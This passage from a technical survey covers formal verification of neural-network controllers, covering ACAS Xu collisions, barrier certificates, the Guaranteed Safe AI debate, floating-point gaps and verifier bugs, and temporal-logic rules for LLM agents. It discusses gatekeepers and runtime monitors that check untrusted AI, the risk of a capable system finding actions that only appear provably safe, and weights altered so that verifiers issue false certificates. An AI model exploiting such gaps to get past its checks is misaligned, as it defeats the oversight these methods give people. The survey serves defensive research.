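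With interval arithmetic, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next offset lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The calculation does not account for the fact that a car on the right steers left, so it includes cases where the car steers further right. After two seconds the range is ±2.25 metres and the proof fails. After ten seconds it is ±57.7 metres, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

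Linear bounds do better because they keep the link between u and x. If x lies between −r and r, the relaxation from the section on small networks places u within 0.25r of −0.5x. The next offset is then at most 0.75r, so the computed range shrinks by a quarter every second, and the verifier can prove the property over any number of seconds. But the range after ten seconds, ±0.056, is 58 times too wide.

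A verifier's sets can also grow because of the shape used to represent them. For example, a state with two variables might rotate by 45 degrees at every step, roughly as the position and speed of a swinging weight do. If the verifier starts with an upright square and encloses the rotated set in the smallest upright box at each step, the box becomes √2 times as wide each time. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Most tools therefore use shapes that can rotate with the states.

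ACAS Xu adds another difficulty because it chooses among five advisories. If a set of states straddles the boundary between two of them, the verifier has to follow both. Over 60 seconds, there could be up to 5⁶⁰ (about 10⁴²) sequences of advisories.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved closed-loop safety for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified collision avoidance systems modelled on early versions of the real ones. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had proved that a collision could not happen with the actual ACAS Xu networks.

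In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the system safe over the full range of speeds. They instead found collisions, usually within a minute of computing, which rules out such a proof. The collisions occurred even under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately and exactly.

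Bak and Tran checked an aircraft collision-avoidance network by working backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 cells, according to position, heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft had been flying at the same altitude. For each cell, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if a given turn led there, then ran the network on those earlier states. If the network would not have ordered that turn, they stopped tracing that path. If it would have, they went back another second. A path that leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system switches on, is an encounter that begins normally and ends in a near mid-air collision.

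The method keeps the number of states finite by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. A proof therefore applies to a system that does the same rounding, not to the original networks. Collisions are easier to transfer, because one can replay the encounter on the original network and check whether the collision still happens. The method only runs the network, so the network's size hardly matters, but the grid has to be small enough to enumerate.

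In one of the collisions, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. Both values mean the intruder is directly behind, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

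The rounded system was proved safe when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The original system allowed a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would probably have missed that collision. In 150 million random encounters where the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one in 21 million ended in a collision, and in none of those was the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, the rate was about one in 88,000. Earlier simulations with noisy sensors and manoeuvring intruders had also produced collisions, but it was unclear whether the noise or the system caused them.

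### Neural controllers in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. One tool, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. The table shows seven of the benchmarks and how many times the network acts before the horizon in each.

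| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Network decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | 50 | proved by all four tools |
| Cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | 20 | proved by three |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | proved by two |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | refuted by three |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | proved by two |
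| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | unsolved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | proved by one, from a smaller starting set |

The quadrotor is the most impressive entry, although six of its twelve variables (the angles and their rates) start at exactly zero. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction.

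Docking has a third as many variables and nobody has solved it. CORA's computed set explodes over the 40 seconds, although simulated flights look stable. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The starting set leaves almost no room for error. Its fastest states have a speed of 0.396, and the speed limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403. An upper bound on speed that is 2% too high therefore makes the proof fail at the starting states.

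The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. Training a controller on sets of states also speeds up verification. On a task in which a robot drives round an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained this way. But what the tools could prove or refute was essentially the same in 2026 as in 2025, and the main gain was in JuliaReach's speed.

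Two of the results depend on how the environment is modelled. VerticalCAS gives a pilot instructions to climb or descend, which the pilot may follow with more or less acceleration. For one initial climb rate, Sasaki and colleagues report a proof of safety if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but a collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one. For the single pendulum, three tools model the network as updating its output every 0.05 seconds and holding it in between, as a real digital controller does, and they prove the property. The fourth, immrax, models the updates as continuous and refutes the property.

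### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A proof that follows the set forward ends at its horizon. To cover all future time, engineers look for a certificate, in this case a function of the state that satisfies a few conditions. Let X₀ be the set of starting states, X_u the set of unsafe states, and D the set of possible disturbances. A barrier function B satisfies

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀
- B(x) > 0 for every x in X_u
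- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), d)) ≤ 0 for every d in D

The system starts in the region where B ≤ 0, no single step can take it out of that region, and the region contains no unsafe state. The system therefore stays safe forever, although the verifier has only examined one step.

Suppose a gust can push the car sideways by up to half a metre every second, and the car's next offset from the lane centre is 0.5x + d, where x is its current offset and d is the gust's push. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 then works as a barrier certificate. A car within 1 metre of the centre will be at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre from it a second later, so it never reaches the unsafe region, which begins at 2 metres.

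In harder cases an engineer can train a neural network to serve as B. The training program proposes a candidate and a verifier checks the conditions. If a condition fails, the program adds the counterexample to the training data and trains a new candidate. Suppose the car starts within half a metre and the first candidate is |x| − 0.5. The verifier finds that a car at 0.5 can reach 0.75, so the next candidate has to allow for that. Since |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the expression B(f(x, π(x), d)) is a ReLU network in this example, and an ordinary network verifier can check it. If the equations of motion contain sines or products, the verifier has to bound those as well.

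A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles at a target, which we can place at x = 0:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than 0

In continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of x, the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0. Without gusts, V(x) = |x| proves that the car returns to the centre of its lane. Close to the target, the decrease in V becomes smaller than the rounding errors, so verifiers usually exclude a small region around the target and prove only that the system reaches that region.

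Both functions guard against the worst disturbance in D. If disturbances are random and occasionally large, no barrier may exist, and the stochastic version puts an average in its place. It requires a function V that is never negative, with

- V(x) ≤ η for every x in X₀
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every x in X_u
- E[V(x_{t+1}) | x_t = x] ≤ V(x) for every safe x

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most η. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

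Suppose that each second the car has an 80% chance of halving its offset and a 20% chance of slipping, which triples the offset. Unless it starts at the exact centre, enough slips in a row will take it out of the lane. Take V(x) = |x|/2, which reaches 1 at the lane's edge. The expected next offset is 0.8 × 0.5|x| + 0.2 × 3|x| = |x|, so V does not rise on average. A car that starts 0.1 metres from the centre therefore leaves the lane with a probability of at most 5%, however long it drives. The true probability is between 1.7% and 5%. The union bound from the previous section would grow with every second. A reach-avoid supermartingale must also fall by a fixed amount on average until the system reaches a target, which bounds the probability of getting there without an accident.

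In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann calls such learned functions neural certificates. She notes that a certificate may be very hard to find but is much easier to check, so an untrusted AI system can search for one and a small trusted program can check it. However, the checker has to cover the whole region of states, which gets harder with every added variable. The proof also depends on f being accurate. If the tyres slip one time in four instead of one in five, the expected next offset is 1.125|x|, and the certificate no longer proves the 5% bound.

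### A backup controller

Engineers can avoid verifying the main network altogether if they have something simpler to fall back on. The design has three parts: a main controller, which may be a network of any size; a backup controller simple enough to verify; and a runtime monitor that decides which of them acts. Let R be a set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. When the main controller proposes an action a in state x, the monitor checks whether

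f(x, a) ∈ R

and hands over to the backup if not. If the system starts in R, it stays in R, whatever the main controller proposes.

Suppose a car approaches a parked lorry at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The backup controller brakes fully, which takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the network commanded an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second, the car would cover 2.0 metres, reach 20.2 metres per second, and then need another 40.8 metres to stop, or 42.8 metres in total. The monitor therefore allows the acceleration if the lorry is 45 metres away, and brakes if it is 42 metres away.

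This design is one of the few that scale to very large models, because it doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. The proof still assumes that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 2.5, a car that starts braking at 42 metres hits the lorry at nearly 14 metres per second. The design also needs a safe state to fall back to, such as a stopped car. An aircraft in flight has to keep moving, and for many software agent tasks it is unclear what the backup would do. An over-cautious monitor is also a problem, because a car that keeps braking when there is no danger is useless.

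### From the scene to the pixels

In all these examples the controller knows the state. The monitor was simply told that the lorry was 42 metres away. A real car has to infer the distance from sensors, and if it uses a camera, the loop becomes

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(c(x_t, w_t)))

where c turns the scene into an image and w_t stands for everything else that affects the pixels, such as the light, the colour of the lorry and the dirt on the lens. Physicists have good equations for the motion of a car. Nobody has a usable one for c, because it would need a description of every object the camera might see. Bak and Tran's grid is no help either. A picture of 100 × 100 pixels, with each pixel rounded to black or white, has 2^10,000 versions.

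A generative model of images can stand in for c. Engineers train this second network, G(x, z), on photographs to produce an image from the state x and a short list of extra numbers z. Because G is a network, a verifier can join it to the controller and treat the two as one network whose only inputs are x and z. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues used this approach for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. The cGAN benchmark in the annual competition for network verifiers has a similar design. A generator takes the distance to the vehicle ahead and four other numbers and produces an image of that vehicle, and a second network has to recover the distance from the image. α,β-CROWN almost completely solved this benchmark.

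This improves on boxes of pixels because a single number in the input now covers every movement of the vehicle towards or away from the camera. But nothing guarantees that the generator can produce every image the camera could record. If the training photographs contain no snow, the verified set probably contains none either. The set may also include images that no camera would ever record, and an engineer would learn little from a counterexample among those.

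An engineer can test how well G covers real photographs. If each of 3,000 fresh photographs lies within some small distance of an image that G produces, then, with 95% confidence, at most one in 1,000 photographs from the same source lies farther away. The controller must then also be robust to image changes of up to that distance, and the guarantee for real photographs is statistical rather than worst-case because G's coverage is estimated from a sample.

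Another option is to assume a limit on the perception error and prove the rest. If the estimated distance is never off by more than 2 metres, the proof succeeds once the monitor in the example requires 44.8 metres instead of 42.8. The assumption still has to come from tests, and perception errors tend to persist, since a low sun that blinds the camera in one frame will also blind it in the next thirty.

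### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in general, under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Their design has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This roughly matches Seshia's S, E and Φ, but E may now have to include human bodies, markets and elections.

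Most of the dispute concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a symbolic description of the threats that matter. Dickson's example of formal methods at their best is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal methods to show that bugs would not make the on-board software fail, but they made no claim about whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate to about 40%.

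Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single, deliberately minimal cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing Python code, argues similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Both critics single out Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines that provably make nothing dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

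Omohundro, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, replied in early 2025 that nobody had suggested predicting what a DNA sequence does to people. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. More generally, engineers can design systems that behave simply enough to model instead of modelling the world as they find it. Chip makers, for example, follow design rules that keep their circuits predictable.

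Omohundro is right about what needs proving for the synthesiser. Checking sequences against a list requires no biology, and verifiers already handle similar properties. But the board that writes the list must now make the biological judgements. It can't list sequences that nobody has studied yet, and a customer might join permitted fragments into something the board would have refused. The reply also works best for machines that people design from scratch, and offers much less for a chatbot whose effects depend on what its readers do next.

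Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, accepts that guarantees hold relative to a formal model and looks for ways to handle the model's errors. The programme's planned modelling language should express both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that can't be assigned a probability. A runtime monitor would compare incoming observations with the model and raise an alarm when they disagree. It would detect the wet road once the car had begun to slide, but an alarm raised after the first surprise may come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

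**The specification.** Dickson doubts that anyone can define the harms in question. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so even a perfect test for truth would not detect misinformation. Ammann suggests specifications that compare acting with doing nothing, for instance

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ θ

This helps where inaction is also dangerous. If a power grid has a 5% chance of a blackout without intervention and a 3% chance with it, the intervention passes even with θ = 0. However, somebody still has to define "harm" and choose θ. Ammann treats those choices as partly political and has funded work on how the people affected could take part in them. None of the replies contains a specification for misinformation.

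Hatfield-Dodds's first objection is that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify (see the section on network size). Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, and proposes a gatekeeper instead. The AI system can compute its answer by any method, but it must also provide a proof that the answer meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the answer can affect anything.

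This answers the objection, for the same reason that the backup controller works with a network of any size. It also makes the first two premises more important, because the gatekeeper will pass any action that appears safe only because the world model is wrong, and a capable system that searches for actions with proofs may be good at finding such actions. The gatekeeper will also block useful actions that are safe but hard to prove safe.

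A guarantee protects only those who use it. Some advocates would restrict powerful AI to tools that solve formally stated problems and have no goals of their own. Hatfield-Dodds expects such tools to perform worse than ordinary machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and thinks they would not remain tools for long. A user can turn one into an agent by writing a program loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot.

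Omohundro answers that a system which takes formal problems and returns proved solutions can do anything people need. He concedes that small AI models running on phones may soon be powerful enough to cause harm, and concludes that infrastructure has to withstand attacks by AI. Dickson expects AI to become useful for building models of the environment only when it is already too late. Omohundro's optimism has held up for mathematics and software, since AI systems now write long formal proofs, but a better prover does not supply the missing data about brains and cells.

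### ARIA changes course

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The programme had three strands: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications.

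ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models into the tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons. First, frontier AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency put the money into larger and faster work on tools. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. In giving the second reason, Ammann comes close to conceding Hatfield-Dodds's point about adoption, though the reason concerns governments more than markets.

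The tools are meant for many AI agents working on proofs in parallel. One idea is a database that accepts a new entry only with a proof that it violates no existing constraints. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as agents take over the proving. Part of the funding goes to ways for people to examine those specifications and assumptions.

The applications now begin with cybersecurity, and software-only projects have become eligible. Ammann points to AI's growing ability to attack computer systems, and to HACMS, an American military research programme. In HACMS, verified components, among them the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle has been that the work of proving grows too fast as systems get larger, and AI may change that.

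The critics' main objection is also weakest for software, because a program's environment is mostly other programs and a processor, which people designed to follow written rules. ARIA still lists power grids, medical devices and transport as later targets, partly using a main controller with a monitor and a backup. Ammann suggests that verification of climate or epidemic models may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in May 2026 ARIA had not yet decided whether to invite another round of applications.

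## Checking that the proof covers the program that runs

Even with a perfect model of the environment, a proof may not cover the program that controls the car or the aircraft. Most verifiers treat a network's weights and signals as real numbers with unlimited precision, but the running program uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits.

### Rounding and the order of addition

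The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits. It can represent 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not the next whole number. In this format

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

because the sum in brackets rounds back down to 16,777,216. In a different order, the same three numbers give

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both results are 1. A neuron computes a long sum, so its value can also depend on the order in which the machine adds the terms. That order varies with the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On some systems the order changes between runs.

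The differences are usually tiny, but they can break a property that holds exactly for real numbers. With real numbers, the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that a 32-bit program computing softsign returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. If the bank's credit network used this function, a verifier could prove that a higher income never lowers the score, but the running program could still lower it.

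### Verified networks that misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to find images that a complete verifier had declared robust, even though a permitted change made the running network give a different answer. They concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no guarantee against someone who maliciously chooses the inputs or weights.

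Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks for handwritten digits that behave differently on different machines. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. All eight verifiers the researchers tried, including two components of α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified images for the networks whose behavior depends on precision, although the proofs were correct for real numbers. Ordinary testing would also have missed the problem if the network behaved well on the developer's machine.

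A verifier that has itbeen formally verified can also issue false certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that uses the Lipschitz method, computes in exact fractions, and has been formally proved correct. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary images found none at the distances normally used to evaluate these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

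Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Rounding is therefore a serious worry for engineers who download a network from a stranger, though a minor one if they trained it themselves.

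### What it costs to allow for rounding

A verifier can stay sound by adding the largest possible rounding error to its bounds. In the Lipschitz method, the network's top class must lead by more than Lε, where L limits how fast the lead can change and ε is the distance. Murray requires a lead of more than

Lε + E

where E limits how far rounding can shift the lead for any input within that distance. The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify for six networks in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten E.

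| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

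The heavy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its inputs. Rounding errors grow with the overall size of the input, which is 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 but only 35 times ε for the 62 characters. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the network for the characters has the same architecture.

Numerical precision matters even more. Allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of inputs the method certified in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it certified none. This is a problem for large models, because the processors that run them work best with 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

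Murray's method takes little compute, at a few milliseconds per certificate. The older verifier ERAN also allows for rounding, but its allowances multiply through the layers. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that ERAN could prove both correct and robust fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray's comparison undercounted ERAN's rounding errors.

These guarantees still depend on how the machine rounds. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the main theory does not allow for. Szász and colleagues note that interval-style bounds are sound if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

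Another approach is to translate the network into C and give it to a verifier for ordinary software, which already models floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs, with 15 minutes for each. On average the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones, while ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Most tools could handle single layers but almost no complete networks, and the largest network had only 170,000 parameters.

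A counterexample found by a network verifier is much more likely than a proof to hold for the program that runs. Network verifiers had refuted 208 properties, and Manino and colleagues confirmed 206 of these refutations by running the counterexamples in C.

### Quantized weights

Engineers often quantize a network before deploying it, rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, rounding moves each weight by up to 0.0039, and the weighted sum in a neuron with 50 inputs between −1 and 1 can change by almost 0.2. A proof about the original network carries over to the quantized one only if the property was proved with a margin larger than the resulting change in the network's output.

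Quantization can also remove part of the problem. If the signals are whole numbers too, adding them in any order gives the same sum, as long as it stays within the format's range. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend quantized networks, and Szász and colleagues regard fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a promising route to sound proofs. The engineer then has to verify the quantized network itself, including the rounding between its layers. Many language models quantize only their weights, so the engineer still has to verify the quantized network, but the machine adds floating-point numbers, whose sum can depend on the order.

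### When is a counterexample valid?

In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample even if it violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. For example, the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never outputs more than 2 when its inputs lie between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, however, a tool could submit x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0, for which y is 2.0001. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changed the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct.

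Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output. If the output also meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, any tool that claimed a proof receives the penalty for a wrong answer. If the output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but cannot be used against another tool's proof.

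Suppose the property is that y is less than 2. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample because y is exactly 2 there. If rounding made the reference program return 1.99999, the tool that found this input would still get its points, and a tool that wrongly claimed a proof would keep its points too. So two tools can still both score with contradictory answers, but only when the output is within 0.0001 of the limit.

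Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit might be classified differently on another machine. Using the same software version each time makes the verdict repeatable, but it does not show which answer is correct in exact real arithmetic.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported a proof for every instance in the vision transformer benchmark, but the proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of these properties, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error. The tool ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 may also be unsound.

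In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test verifiers on properties known to be false, so any proof of one must be wrong. They trained 26 small networks with planted counterexamples and kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced ten false proofs when run with one of its splitting strategies. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29, and nobody has found the exact cause.

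The ten false proofs came from a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. Some image networks contain a layer that slides a small window across the image and averages the values inside it. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. The developers have since fixed the bug. Two tools that share a faulty library can easily give the same wrong answer, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

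The competition now includes SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues note that any proof reported on this benchmark probably indicates a bug. The absence of reported proofs is less informative, because the benchmark's networks have at most 75 inputs and use only a few types of layer.

### Certificates

Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate for each answer, which a much simpler program can check. A counterexample needs no separate certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. Certifying that a property holds takes more work, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a method for doing this in the Marabou verifier.

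The certificate contains the tree of cases from the search, with a list of multipliers for each final case. In the small network's proof that y is at most 2.5, one case has both neurons on, so y = 2x₁. A counterexample in this case would need y > 2.5. The certificate gives the multiplier 2 for x₁ ≤ 1 and the multiplier 1 for the other two facts. Together they yield

2.5 < y = 2x₁ ≤ 2

which is impossible. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, and to confirm that the cases cover every possibility. If rounding errors have spoiled a certificate, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

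Certificates can be very large. Those for ACAS Xu averaged about 302,000 lists of multipliers, because Marabou recorded every intermediate fact it derived. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove the facts that the final proof does not need. This left about 53,000 lists and cut the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer.

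The method also reduced memory use. Marabou had run out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. With a simpler version of the method it never ran out, and the number of completed proofs rose from 82 to 107. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, finding the proof had taken 1,278 seconds and checking the certificate 1,633. The new method reduced the checking time to 266 seconds.

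The checker also has to be trustworthy. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one that uses exact arithmetic, and they proved its central argument correct in the theorem prover Imandra (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). On small networks for robot navigation, their checker took about 106 seconds per certificate, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. They have not yet proved that the complete program accepts only valid certificates.

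*TorchLean* (2026) applies the same idea in the proof assistant Lean. It treats outside solvers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export. Work on rebuilding α,β-CROWN inside Lean continues. Tools that give probabilistic guarantees do not produce certificates yet, partly because a checker would need formal libraries for probability theory. Even an exact check of a certificate only rules out errors by the verifier. If the certificate describes the network in real numbers, the check does not show that the running program behaves the same way.

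### When the model changes

Fine-tuning a network, which means training it further on new examples, changes its weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Parts of it may still be useful. Suppose fine-tuning turns the small network into

y = ReLU(1.1x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The input to the first ReLU has changed by at most 0.1, so y has also changed by at most 0.1. The old proof showed that y was at most 2, so the new y is at most 2.1. No new search is needed to prove that y is still at most 2.5. Differential verification uses this kind of argument to compare a network with a pruned or quantized version of itself. Murray notes that these methods, too, assume real arithmetic for both networks.

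If the old proof's margin is too small to cover the change, the verifier can still reuse the proof's list of cases. For the changed network, the three final cases give upper bounds of 2, 2.1 and 2.1, so three calculations prove the property. A fresh search would need five, because the first bound and one of the next two would be too loose. In 2023 Shubham Ugare and colleagues tested this approach on slightly altered networks, including quantized ones. On average it made verification 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

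A barrier function can also remain valid after the controller is retrained. In the lane-keeping example, the controller halves the car's offset every second, a gust adds up to half a metre, and |x| − 1 is a barrier function. If the retrained controller leaves 40% of the offset each second, the same function still works, because a car at 1 metre moves to at most 0.9 metres. If it leaves 60%, the car can reach 1.1 metres, and the engineer needs another function, such as |x| − 1.25.

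These checks require the engineer to know what has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on other companies' language models, which those companies may update without notice. After an update, the safety evidence describes a model that is no longer in use, and the engineer has no access to the new model's weights.

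### What technical standards ask for

Few standards deal with evidence of this kind. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) lists three that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety. All three describe a similar division of labour, in which a safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and an expert in formal methods encodes those limits for a verifier. IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries such as chemical plants, does not cover neural networks.

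In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. The agency asks applicants to verify that converting and optimising the trained model has not harmed its required properties. A proof about the trained weights of a network like those in ACAS Xu would therefore be only part of the evidence. The applicant would also have to account for quantization, the compiled code and the processor on board.

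## Verifying agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model calls tools to read files, query databases or send messages, and uses each result to choose its next call. The model is too large to verify, but it affects the outside world only through these calls and what it writes to its user. An ordinary program can check the calls, as the runtime monitor did for the car's main controller.

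### A rule for an office agent

Suppose an office agent may read confidential records and send email, and its employer sets one rule: after reading a confidential record, never send email outside the organisation. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- G p: p holds now and at every later step
- F p: p holds now or at some later step
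- X p: p holds at the next step
- p W q: p holds until q does, or forever if q never does

Each tool call counts as one step. Write c for a step at which the agent reads a confidential record and e for a step at which it sends email outside the organisation. The rule is then

G(c → G ¬e)

In words, whenever the agent reads a confidential record, it sends no outside email from then on.

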